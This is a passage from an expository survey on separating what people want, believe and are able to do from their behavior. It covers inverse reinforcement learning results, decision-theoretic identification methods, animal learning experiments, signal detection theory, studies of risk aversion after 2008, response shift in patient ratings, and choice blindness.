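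But the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead we assume a server plans. Andy Murray won 72% of his service games against Djokovic. If he planned for the whole game, his choices would imply beliefs that gave him only a 58% chance of winning it. If he planned only to the end of each point, the implied chance would be 72%. Anderson and colleagues chose between such models by how well they fitted. Across ten pairings of top players, the best-fitting model assumed planning to the end of the point in four cases, one serve at a time in three, and for the whole game in one. A purely descriptive model fitted best in the other two.

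Whether servers want only to win is also debatable. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same collection of match records to study servers' risk-taking. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return, so it leads to more rallies. Dupuy assumed that players choose perfectly and interpreted excessive caution as a liking for winning rallies. Of 151 players, 119 appeared to have this liking, and the estimate was statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this liking, a player's chance of winning a match would rise by 2.4 percentage points, and expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would rise by $33,000.

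Dupuy's evidence that players enjoy rallies is that top players spend about 90% of their practice time on them, even though servers win about 45% of their points with unreturned serves. This is weak evidence, because players also have to practice for the games in which they receive. According to Anderson and colleagues, an earlier study of the same trade-off by Klaassen and Magnus treated departures from the best strategy as small inefficiencies. A cautious serve might therefore reflect a taste for rallies, a poor choice, or a mistaken belief about how often a riskier serve would land in.

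An observer who ignores skill could also mistake a sensible choice for timidity, because a tennis player with poor control will usually do better to aim serves well inside the lines. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) estimates how widely each college player's serves scatter around the point aimed at, and calculates the best target from that scatter.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's beliefs from their errors in controlling machines. They assumed that a user chooses nearly the best action given what she believes the controls do. If the observer knows her goal, a poor action is evidence of the result she expected. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. A program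 could then help a player by inferring what she expected an action to do and producing that result.

This method needs more than one task. If the player only ever has to reach one target, her actions are compatible with the belief that every button takes her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs about the controls had to explain her actions in all of them. They found that the beliefs were usually too difficult to learn when the rewards were also unknown. They assumed that the player's beliefs stay the same during data collection, which suits a practiced player better than a beginner. If a player understood the controls but often hit the wrong button, the method would tend to attribute her slips to false beliefs.

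### Choices between pieces of a history

The woman can choose whether to train tonight, but not whether she is already fit. An observer could still ask her which of two evenings she would prefer. In both she rests and is unfit the next day, but in one she starts out fit. The future is the same in both, so her beliefs about it don't affect the comparison. If she values being fit, she prefers the evening on which she is fit, and if she values only training, she is indifferent.

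Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed a general method from choices of this kind. A partial trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that stops partway through. In their example, someone watches two clips of a robot on a grid and wants it to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A, the robot takes one step left to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of −1. If she counted only the rewards within the clips, she would always prefer A, which totals −1, to B, which totals −2.

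It makes more sense for her to consider where each clip leaves the robot. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 and lies two steps from the end of clip B and five steps from the left edge, where clip A ends. She then values the end of clip B at 8 and the left edge at 5. Clip B totals −2 + 8 = 6 and clip A totals −1 + 5 = 4, so she prefers B. But if she believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, then the left edge is only two steps from the treasure and she values it at 8. Clip A now totals −1 + 8 = 7, so she prefers A, even though her goal is the same.

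Marklund and Van Roy call this score the *bootstrapped return*. For a trajectory that ends in state s_T, it is

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

where the sum adds up the rewards along the way and V is how much reward she expects afterwards. V contains her beliefs about the future, and they need not be correct. An alternative score, the *cumulative advantage*, adds up how much worse each action is than the best one available. An observer who uses it has to assume that her beliefs are correct. If she prefers clip A because she wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, he will infer that she likes the left edge. With the bootstrapped return, he can attribute her choice to V.

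Their *Alignment Theorem* gives conditions under which this separation works. The first axiom is that a reward function represents her preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she has some picture of how the world continues after any partial trajectory, and she prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she would prefer the complete futures she imagines following the first to those she imagines following the second. In this picture, where a trajectory ends must also not affect how much time the world spends in each state in the long run.

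If both axioms hold, at least one pair of r and V fits her choices, and r correctly represents her preferences between complete futures in every pair that fits. Her imagined future affects r only by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change the preferences r represents. For example, a chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent's queen is captured, but a correct r would reward only winning the game.

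The second axiom fails for someone who thinks that one path leads to permanent happiness and another to permanent misery. It can also fail for someone who ignores what comes after the clip. For example, suppose a step from state 1 is worth 1, a step from state 2 is worth −1, and V is 0 everywhere. This person would rather see the robot move from state 1 to state 2, which scores 1, than wait in state 1, which scores 0. But the waiting robot has better prospects, because moving to state 2 is the worst thing that could happen next. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states and actions repairs this case, and that their method then still finds the right rewards.

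If an observer asked a robot's owner the same questions in spring and autumn and found the same r but a different V, he could conclude that her values had stayed the same. He couldn't conclude that her beliefs about the world had changed, because V also reflects how well she expects things to go. She might value the left edge less because she has learned that the grid doesn't wrap around, or because the robot has become worse at finding its way.

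### When tastes and beliefs both move

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) allows tastes and beliefs to change at the same time. For example, a student may be learning which career she would enjoy while her view of the job market changes. The observer sees how often people choose each option from many different menus after each history of earlier choices, and also sees which state of the world then occurs.

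In another of Duraj's examples, an employer at a job fair decides whom to hire, and the observer later learns whether each person hired did the job well. The employer may underestimate one group of applicants, or may value good work less when someone from that group does it. Either would lower the group's hiring rate, so a single hiring rate can't show whether one or both are responsible. Additional menus can help. For example, if the employer also chose between bets on a new worker's performance, those choices would be evidence of the employer's beliefs.

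An observer can test whether the beliefs are accurate by seeing what happens afterwards. Suppose the bets show that the employer hires only applicants they think have at least a 70% chance of success. If only half of the people hired succeed, the observer can tell that the employer's beliefs are wrong without knowing why.

Duraj assumes that people's private information doesn't depend on the menu they face, that they cannot influence how their tastes and beliefs develop, and that nothing happens that they had considered impossible. The general model also uses Savage's convention that a prize is worth the same in every state. If we accept that convention, we can use Duraj's result to follow changing tastes and beliefs, but we can't use it to find out whether the stallholder has little use for money when it rains.

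### Measuring a belief indirectly

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, drops that convention. For example, a man is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. An observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Her bets on his recovery don't directly reveal her belief, because money would be worth more to her if he recovered.

Tsakas's solution is to have the wife bet on something else. Her husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She knows the odds but not which he received. She bets on whether he got the drug, with one bet that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each bet, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so money is worth the same to her either way.

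Suppose the bets show that she would give the drug a 60% chance if he recovered and a 20% chance if he didn't. If m is her overall probability of recovery, then

0.6m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.5

so m is 0.75. Recovery on the placebo has a probability of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the placebo itself has a probability of 0.5. She therefore gives him a 60% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial.

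Her other choices now reveal her values. Suppose that, without the trial, she is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money were worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference would mean she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. Since she gives him 60%, and assuming she is risk-neutral, money must be worth six times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralyzed.

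Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, because the method replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Once the wife knows how her husband's health turned out, she must not care which treatment he received, though she might if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also think that the drug makes a difference, because otherwise both bets would give the same answer and we would learn nothing about recovery from them. Tsakas considers Lu's method very promising but notes that it may need a large data set.

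Another approach uses people's influence over events. Drèze describes a sailor who may meet a storm that could cause minor damage or break his mast. Taking a crew would make a broken mast less likely. Suppose his insurer offers to pay him more after either kind of damage, and he values the offer equally with or without the crew. Since the crew changes the odds of the two kinds of damage, the extra payment for each must be worth the same to him. An observer can then use these payments as a common unit of value to infer the sailor's probabilities from his bets.

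The crew can't affect whether there is a storm, but a weather forecast changes the probability of one, and the two kinds of evidence together can cover all three outcomes. In general, actions and forecasts must produce as many independent sets of probabilities as there are outcomes. Drèze thinks this condition will fail in many situations, and probably in most. The approach also assumes that taking a crew doesn't change what money is worth to the sailor after a given outcome, which is false if, for example, he would have to share any insurance payment with the crew.

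### Can we test what each method assumes?

| Result | What the observer sees | What he infers | What he holds fixed or assumes he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Choices with less and more information | Beliefs and values | Information changes only beliefs; people expect signals as often as they come |
| Cao and colleagues | Policies in two environments | Values | Values stay the same; beliefs are correct; choice is softmax |
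| Anderson and colleagues | Serves and their results | Beliefs | Servers want only to win; how far ahead they plan |
| Reddy and colleagues | Control of a machine on several tasks | Beliefs about the controls | The goals are known; beliefs stay the same |
| Marklund and Van Roy | Choices between partial trajectories | Values | She has one consistent picture of how the world continues |
| Duraj | Choices from many menus, and later events | Changing tastes and beliefs | A prize is worth the same in every state |
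| Tsakas | Bets on a related event | Beliefs | She doesn't care about the related event for its own sake |
| Drèze | Bets under different actions and forecasts | Beliefs and values | Actions don't change what money is worth in a given state |

Most of these methods infer one component by holding another fixed, but an observer who wants to know what changed over the summer can't assume in advance that any component stayed the same. He can instead run a complete set of tests in spring and again in autumn. Beliefs, values and abilities may then all change between the two rounds, as long as they stay the same during each one.

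A complete set of observations for the commuter would include the reports, the painkiller and a bonus for each ride, to measure how closely her choices follow the worth of her options. If that sensitivity hasn't changed, a bonus worth 4 raises her cycling from 20% of days to 80%. If it has halved, cycling must have been worth −4, and the same bonus raises her cycling only to 50%. But it would also rise only to 50% if she chose as carefully as ever and now cared half as much about everything, including the bonus. So these tests can't separate a general loss of interest from a loss of care in choosing.

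Observations can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no reward function may fit both policies. In the training example, the medicine should lower the worth of training by the same amount on fit and unfit days. If the woman trains less only on unfit days, either her values changed or another assumption is false. But this check would miss a medicine that made training equally unpleasant on all days, and the observer would still be misled.

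A similar test can rule out, but not confirm, that people are learning about fixed tastes. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) show in *Dynamic Random Utility* that such learning implies *consumption inertia*. A viewer who chooses comedies because she expects to enjoy them more can't also be certain that she will prefer thrillers next month, since she would then already have changed her mind. So if many such viewers choose comedies now and all of them switch next month, they can't be rational learners with fixed tastes. If some choose comedies again, they might be learners, but changing tastes could also produce that pattern.

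Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem sets a more general limit. It assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy. If we count what she has been told as part of her situation, that policy includes what she would do after every report, painkiller and bonus. If her planner could be anything, she could respond to all of them exactly as described here and have any values. The tests work only if we assume some restriction on how she chooses, such as that she cycles more often when cycling is worth more to her.

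## Which experiments have separated wanting, knowing and being able?

An experimenter can change one thing on purpose and see how behavior responds, which the commuter's observer could only imagine doing. Psychologists have done this with animals since at least 1930, and economists tried it with investors after the 2008 financial crisis. Each experimenter has to assume that the change affected only what it was meant to affect.

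### Rats that already knew the way

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days, then found food every day from day 11 on. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

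The rats that always found food had needed many days to run the maze that well, so one meal is unlikely to have taught the third group the route. They had apparently learned it during the ten days without food, when they had little reason to hurry to the end. Tolman concluded that an animal can learn something without any change in its behavior, which he called *latent learning* (Ormrod, 2008). An observer who judged the rats' knowledge by their running would have thought they learned the maze overnight.

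The food changed the rats' belief about what was at the end of the maze, which gave them a reason to use the rest of what they knew. It didn't change their final values, because they were hungry throughout.

The argument assumes that ten days in the maze had not made the rats faster learners, for instance by getting them used to the place. A calmer rat might learn more from one meal, though it would have to learn a great deal more to explain the result. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, the rats that never found food also improved a little over 17 days. Perhaps they had some weak reason to reach the end, such as getting out.

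### Spoiling the food

Tolman and Honzik gave rats a reason to use what they knew, whereas Adams and Dickinson removed one in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. To make the pellets unpleasant, they then let one group eat them and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the comparison group.

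The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The first group pressed less. Because no pellets came, these rats couldn't have learned from experience that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

The experimenters also measured how much the rats valued the pellets in a second way, by recording how many they ate when they didn't have to work for them. With most of the methods described so far, researchers have to infer values from the same behavior they are trying to explain.

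Someone who counted only lever presses could wrongly conclude that a rat still wanted the pellets, because a rat with a strong habit may go on pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing more when the reward depends on the number of presses than when it depends mainly on how much time has passed. The usual explanation is that in the second case pressing faster earns little extra, so the rat stops tracking what its pressing achieves and forms a habit.

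Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later found a further complication when they changed rats' hunger instead of making them ill. Rats that had learned to press while hungry often kept pressing after a full meal, unless they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, a rat has to learn by tasting that the pellets are worth less to it when it is full. Its behavior then depends on a belief about its own wants, and that belief can be out of date. (The salt-starved rats described earlier needed no such tasting. But their lever only signaled salt, and they didn't have to press it to get any.)

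We also can't tell from the rats' refusal to press what the illness changed. They may have come to dislike the taste of the pellets, or they may have liked it as much as before but expected the pellets to make them sick. People can feel the dislike without the expectation. Someone who catches a stomach bug after eating oysters may find oysters disgusting for years, even though she knows they didn't make her sick.

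### Is the rat keener, or is the lever lighter?

Rats will also press a lever for pulses of electricity to certain parts of the brain. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (2013) explains that they don't get full and that they work tirelessly when the stimulation is strong. An experimenter can therefore vary the reward precisely and measure how much work it produces. In early studies, researchers assumed that any drug that made rats press faster had made the stimulation more rewarding, which *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) calls the "more is better" approach.

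A rat may press a lever more because it wants the reward more or because pressing has become easier. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit of Rewards?* (2010) gives the example of a rat pressing a lever with a heavy counterweight for brain stimulation at 40 pulses a second. If a drug makes the rat press much more, the drug may have made its reward circuits more sensitive or made the lever feel lighter. At 70 pulses a second, the same drug would seem to do far less, because the rat would already be pressing close to its limit.

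Researchers tried to solve this problem with the *curve-shift method*. They tested each rat at many pulse frequencies and plotted its response rate against frequency, which gives an S-shaped curve that rises to a ceiling. If a drug dulls the reward, stronger stimulation should make up for it, so the curve should shift sideways but keep the same ceiling. If the drug makes the rat clumsy or weak, the rat should press slowly however strong the stimulation, so the ceiling should drop.

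This reasoning works for a rat that can't press fast, but not for one that finds pressing tiring. The second rat may still press at full speed when the stimulation is very strong, but not bother when it is weak. Its curve then moves sideways, as it would if the stimulation had become less rewarding. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* (2020) notes that researchers typically treat the method as a "gold standard", but argues that its results are fundamentally ambiguous.

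The *reward-mountain model* addresses this by varying both the strength of each reward and the work required to earn it. How much the rat works depends on both, so the results form a surface over two axes. The curve-shift method shows only a two-dimensional outline of that surface, which can look the same whether the surface has moved along one axis or the other.

In a simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, the strength of the reward at a pulse frequency F is

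strength = F² / (F² + H²)

where H is the frequency that produces half the maximum reward. The rat spends half its time working when this strength equals the price divided by M. The number M is therefore the price at which it would still work half the time for the strongest possible reward. Suppose the usual price is 4 presses.

| Condition | H | M | Frequency at which the rat works half the time, at a price of 4 | Price at which it works half the time, for the strongest reward |
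|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60 | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| Drug A makes the circuit more sensitive | 30 | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| Drug B makes pressing feel easier | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Both drugs halve the frequency in the fourth column, so they would look similar in a curve-shift experiment, but they differ in the last column. When the 2010 study varied both the strength of the reward and the work required to get it, cocaine mainly increased how much work rats would do, by a factor of two to four. This counted against the long-held view that cocaine makes the reward circuit more sensitive.

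But a higher M can have several causes. *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking* (2014) lists a change in the payoff from working for the stimulation, a rescaling of the reward signal after the brain has added up the pulses, and a change in the payoff from other activities. A rat on cocaine might enjoy the stimulation more, mind the effort less, or have lost interest in other activities, such as grooming. The model shows roughly where in the brain's processing a drug acts, but this doesn't separate wanting from being able. The model also assumes that the rat has learned the current strength of the stimulation and how much work is needed to earn it.

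### Separating skill from a readiness to say yes

Psychologists who study perception have been more successful at measuring ability. Suppose a radiologist checks scans for tumors and reports more of them in autumn than in spring. She may have become better at seeing tumors or just readier to report them. *Signal detection theory* separates these explanations by comparing the share of tumors she reports (hits) with the share of healthy patients in whom she reports one (false alarms).

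In the standard version, each scan gives her an impression of some strength. Impressions from healthy patients average 0, and those from patients with tumors average d′. Both vary around their averages in the bell shape of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. She says yes whenever an impression is stronger than some cutoff. If z converts a percentage into the matching point on the normal curve, then

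d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Lowering the cutoff raises both hits and false alarms and leaves d′ the same. A loss of skill lowers d′.

An observer might hope to read her beliefs or values from the cutoff. Her best policy is to say yes when an impression is at least R times as likely to come from a patient with a tumor as from a healthy one, where

R = (chance of no tumor / chance of a tumor) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

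The corresponding cutoff is d′/2 + ln(R)/d′. The first fraction in R contains her beliefs and the second contains her values, and these affect what she does only through their product.

| What changed | Chance of a tumor, as she judges it | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | d′ | R | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (spring) | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Beliefs: she thinks tumors are commoner | 67% | 1 | 2 | ½ | 91% | 26% |
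| Values: she dreads missing one more | 50% | 2 | 2 | ½ | 91% | 26% |
| Skill: she sees them less clearly | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% |

The theory can identify the loss of skill, but it can't distinguish the second row from the third, because the observable behavior is the same in both. The starting point in a drift-diffusion model can be interpreted in the same two ways. A lower cutoff might also be a mistake, since she won't necessarily put it in the best place.

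Telling her the true odds would help, as telling the commuter the risk of a crash did. Suppose the hospital tells her that one scan in ten shows a tumor, and she believes it. If only her beliefs had changed, R will now be 9 and she will catch 46% of tumors. If she dreads misses twice as much, R will be 4.5 and she will catch 60%.

This assumes that impressions from both groups vary equally. If tumors vary in appearance more than healthy tissue does, the formula for d′ can show a change in skill when only the cutoff has moved. Researchers check the assumption by varying the payoffs and seeing whether the hits and false alarms follow the predicted curve.

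### After a crash, do people dislike risk more or expect less from it?

People who have lived through a financial crisis often avoid stocks. They may have come to dislike risk, expect lower returns, or just be poorer. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel studied American household surveys from several decades up to 2007. For each household, they calculated stock and bond returns since the year its head was born, and they estimated how heavily people weight recent years against earlier ones. People who had lived through worse stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put less of their money into them.

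The estimates imply that experiences fade slowly. After inflation, American stocks lost about 36% in 2008, compared with an average yearly gain of 8.2%. That year has a weight of about 6.7% in the average return experienced by someone aged 30 in 2009, so it lowers that average by about 3 percentage points. Malmendier and Nagel calculated that this would reduce stock ownership among people her age by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%. The effect on people aged 60 in 2009 would be half as large. For the 30-year-old, the weight of 2008 falls to 3.8% by age 40 and 1.7% by age 60.

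Malmendier and Nagel controlled for wealth, income, age and the year of the survey. They found that bad stock returns made people less willing to invest in stocks but not bonds, while bad bond returns made them less willing to invest in bonds but not stocks. Being poorer should affect both. The pattern is also harder to explain by a general dislike of risk, since long-term bonds are risky too. It fits better with people having learned to expect low returns from one kind of investment. The 2011 version of *Depression Babies* also reports that people with worse stock-market experiences were more pessimistic about future returns. But Malmendier and Nagel didn't try to separate preferences from beliefs, and they say that all four of their measures of risk-taking probably reflect both.

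Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024), in *What makes depression babies different*, tried to separate wanting from knowing by creating a market crash in the laboratory. Some participants invested through the crash, and others only saw it in graphs. All of them later made paid predictions about the market. Those who had experienced the crash took less risk afterwards, but their expectations and separately measured risk preferences did not discernibly change. Participants' risk-taking was related to their measured risk preferences and not to their expectations. This hints that the crash changed preferences, but a correlation across people can't establish that.

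### The same gamble before and after 2008

One way to reduce the influence of beliefs is to offer people a gamble whose odds they know. For *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2017), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales used a 2007 survey of clients of a large Italian bank and had the survey company interview 666 of them again in June 2009. The clients imagined a room with two doors, one with 10,000 euros behind it and the other with nothing. They could instead leave by a service door with a guaranteed sum, which the interviewer raised until they accepted it.

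The median client would give up the gamble for 4,000 euros in 2007, but for only 1,500 in 2009. The share of clients who said they wanted no financial risk at all rose from 16% to 43%.

Guiso and colleagues used the bank's records to test whether lost wealth was responsible. Among 295 clients with no financial losses in the crash, the average *risk premium* (how far below 5,000 euros their price was) rose from 649 to 2,260 euros, about as much as in the rest of the sample. Fear of losing income didn't explain the change either, since government employees and retirees with state pensions, whose incomes were fairly safe, changed at least as much as other people.

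The clients did become somewhat more pessimistic about the stock market, with their average expected return falling from 7.3% to 4.5%. Of those who had estimated the range of possible returns in 2007, 27% refused to in 2009. But clients whose expectations fell further didn't become significantly more averse to risk, and market expectations shouldn't affect a choice between two doors.

But the gamble was hypothetical and a noisy measure. About a third of the clients appeared to enjoy risk in 2007, and the correlation between changes in the two measures of risk aversion was only 0.12. Clients whose answers to the general question became more cautious sold 5.2% of their risky assets a month after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, compared with 2.1% for the others (p = 0.089). For the two-door gamble, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Martin Weber and colleagues surveyed English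 brokerage customers and found that risk-taking fell between September 2008 and March 2009, while measured attitudes to risk did not change. Guiso and colleagues think measured attitudes stayed the same because that survey began when the crisis was already under way.

Stating the odds doesn't fully control for beliefs, because people may not weigh the odds as stated. Suppose the median client values x euros at x raised to some power. If he accepts that his chance is 50%, the fall from 4,000 to 1,500 euros means that the power fell from about 0.76 to 0.37, so larger sums add less to his satisfaction than they used to. The same fall could also occur if each euro were always worth the same to him, but he acted as if his chance of winning had dropped from 40% to 15%. Guiso and colleagues accept that the crisis may have worked this second way, by making bad outcomes more vivid.

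A different gamble, with 5,000 euros behind one door and 10,000 behind the other, could help distinguish the two accounts. He would now sell it for about 7,200 euros on the first account and for 5,750 on the second, if he gives the worse door the same weight as before. The survey did not include such a question.

### Was it fear?

Guiso and colleagues suspected that the crisis had frightened people. To see whether fear alone could have such a large effect, they recruited 249 students and showed about half of them a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. The film contained no news about the economy and cost the students no money. Those who watched it had a risk premium $672 (27%) higher in the two-door gamble. Among students who disliked horror films, the premium was $3,256 for those who watched the film and $2,124 for those who didn't. The film made no difference among the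 other students. Guiso and colleagues left out 27 students who stopped watching within the first minute. They argue that this probably made the effect look smaller, since these students were likely the most frightened.

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, used a gentler method with 162 finance professionals at a trade fair. They showed half of them a chart of a booming market and the other half a chart of a crashing one, and asked how they would invest in those conditions. Each participant could then put any part of 200 Swiss francs into a gamble that had a 50% chance of returning two and a half times the stake and otherwise lost it. One participant in five was paid for real. The boom group invested 57.7% of their francs and the crash group 45.2%. Because the charts were assigned at random, differences in wealth or experience are unlikely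 to explain the gap.

In a second gamble, participants didn't know the odds and had to guess them. If thinking about a crash made them pessimistic, it should have had a larger effect here than in the first gamble. The effect was slightly smaller, with the crash group investing 41.9% on average and the comparison group 50.3%. The crash group's guesses about the chance of winning were 2.8 percentage points lower. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 7 points.

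The crash group also reported more fear. In another experiment, 41 students invested less when they expected painful electric shocks than when they expected mild ones (50.8% against 54.5% in the first half, and 44.0% against 48.7% in the second). Receiving a shock made no difference to how much they invested.

Later studies have mostly failed to find these effects. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, tested students in 2018 and found that thinking about booms or crashes had no effect on their investments. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people. They calculated that about 300 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but they found none. Thinking about a crash hardly frightened anyone in the first experiment, so they made the later versions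 more upsetting. These versions sometimes changed people's emotions but still didn't reduce risk-taking.

Alempaki and colleagues suggest that the 2015 result may have been a false positive or an overestimate, or that the effect may occur only in finance professionals. The last possibility remains open because both follow-up studies tested other people. But this fear is supposed to drive whole markets, so it would be a little surprising if it affected only finance professionals.

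The horror-film result has also become less convincing. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) found that emotions from one situation could affect risky choices in another, but only in men, and cast doubt on some of the links earlier studies had claimed between particular emotions and risk-taking. The largest test so far, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), used film clips in an online experiment with 7,000 participants. It followed a detailed plan fixed in advance and used two clips for each type of emotion, including fear. The clips strongly affected the intended emotions but had no detectable effect on how much risk people took with real money.

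These experiments used fear unrelated to the gamble. An investor who watches her savings shrink is afraid of losing money, and that fear might well affect a choice about money even if a horror film doesn't. But it is much harder to produce without changing her beliefs about markets or how much money she has. Films appealed to researchers because they avoid both problems.

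## Does asking people, or looking at how they decide, settle the matter?

Experimenters who change one thing at a time still have to infer from behavior what the change did. We could instead ask the person whose behavior changed. The commuter could say that she has come to dread a crash, that she now thinks one is more likely, or that her knee hurts, and in everyday life we would usually believe her. Her answer is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies to it as much as to her rides. But we might have better reasons to trust what she says about herself than to trust any one interpretation of how often she cycles.

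Answers can be hard to compare over time. After the 2008 crisis, far more of the Italian bank clients in Guiso and colleagues' survey said they wanted no financial risk. They may have become more cautious. Or "risk" may have made them think of a bad year for shares when they were asked in 2007 and of failing banks when they were asked in 2009, in which case they were answering a different question.

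### When a rating changes but health doesn't

Researchers who study quality of life call this problem *response shift*. They ask patients to rate their own pain, mood and daily functioning before and after treatment. A patient *recalibrates* if she reads the scale differently, for example because she learned during chemotherapy what severe fatigue is like. She *reprioritizes* if some parts of life come to matter more to her and others less, which is a change of values. She *reconceptualizes* if she changes her mind about what "quality of life" includes. Any of these can change her rating even if her health stays the same.

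*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks he should have rated the earlier pain 6. By his present standard, his pain has fallen by one point, not three. Researchers call this second rating of the past a *then-test*. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) points out that the test works only if patients remember their earlier state accurately and judge both dates by the same standard. Bill may not remember his old pain at all, and may instead be inferring it from how he thinks radiation therapy usually goes.

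Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, proposed a method that doesn't rely on memory. It needs several questions about the same thing, such as nausea, pain and fatigue for physical health. For each question, the model assumes that

average rating = intercept + loading × average health

"Health" here is whatever the questions have in common, which the researcher infers from how patients' answers vary together. A question's loading is how strongly its answers follow health. If we set average health before treatment to zero, the question's intercept at that date is its average rating. Oort treats a change in an intercept as recalibration and a change in the size of a loading as reprioritization. He treats it as reconceptualization when a loading moves away from zero or falls to zero, because the question has then started or stopped reflecting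 health. After allowing for these shifts, the researcher compares average health at the two dates and calls the difference "true change".

Suppose all three questions have a loading of 1 and an average rating of 5 in spring, with higher ratings meaning better health. In autumn, the ratings for nausea and fatigue average 4, while the rating for pain still averages 5. Two explanations predict exactly these averages. Either health fell by 1 and patients became more lenient about pain, which raised its intercept by 1, or health stayed the same and patients became stricter about nausea and fatigue.

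A researcher using Oort's method would normally choose the first explanation, because it requires only one question to have shifted. Sébille and colleagues note that the method assumes that only a minority of the questions shift and that most patients shift in the same way. If patients had become stricter by the same amount about all three symptoms, the researcher would report that their health had declined. With only two questions, the researcher could tell that one had shifted relative to the other, but not which one had shifted.

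Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, applied the approach to 485 cancer patients before and after they began drug treatment. Compared with their answers to related questions, patients reported more pain and less happiness after treatment began, but less nervousness and much less difficulty with bathing or dressing. The shift for bathing or dressing was the largest, at about half a standard deviation. Verdam and colleagues classified all four shifts as recalibration.

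The statistics alone don't justify that label. In a later guide to the method, *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021) imagine patients whose pain ratings improve more than the rest of their physical health. They may have grown used to the pain or taken painkillers. The intercept changes in both cases, but only growing used to the pain is recalibration. A loading can also change without any change in priorities. If patients are worried about whether their treatment is working, anxiety may start to affect the rest of their mental health more. Their answers about anxiety will then be more closely related to the rest of their mental health.

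Researchers detected response shift in 130 of the 150 studies reviewed in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023). But they tested an average of about 32 possible effects per study, and only 16% of the 4,868 effects showed a shift. If 5% of the tests gave false alarms, they would account for about 240 of the 793 shifts found. Median effect sizes for recalibration were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for changes in priorities or concepts rarely exceeded 0.15. So response shift probably doesn't distort most group averages much, although a single patient like Bill can still be off by two points.

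### Defending a choice one didn't make

Bill at least knew how he felt now, but the commuter has to know why she stopped cycling, and people can be badly wrong about the reasons for their own choices. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a series of experiments on *choice blindness*. In the first, people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

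Most of the time, people didn't notice that they were explaining a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as its earrings. These explanations differed very little from explanations of real choices. At a supermarket stand, shoppers compared two jams or two teas, then tried what they thought was their choice again, from a jar whose contents the researchers had secretly switched. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

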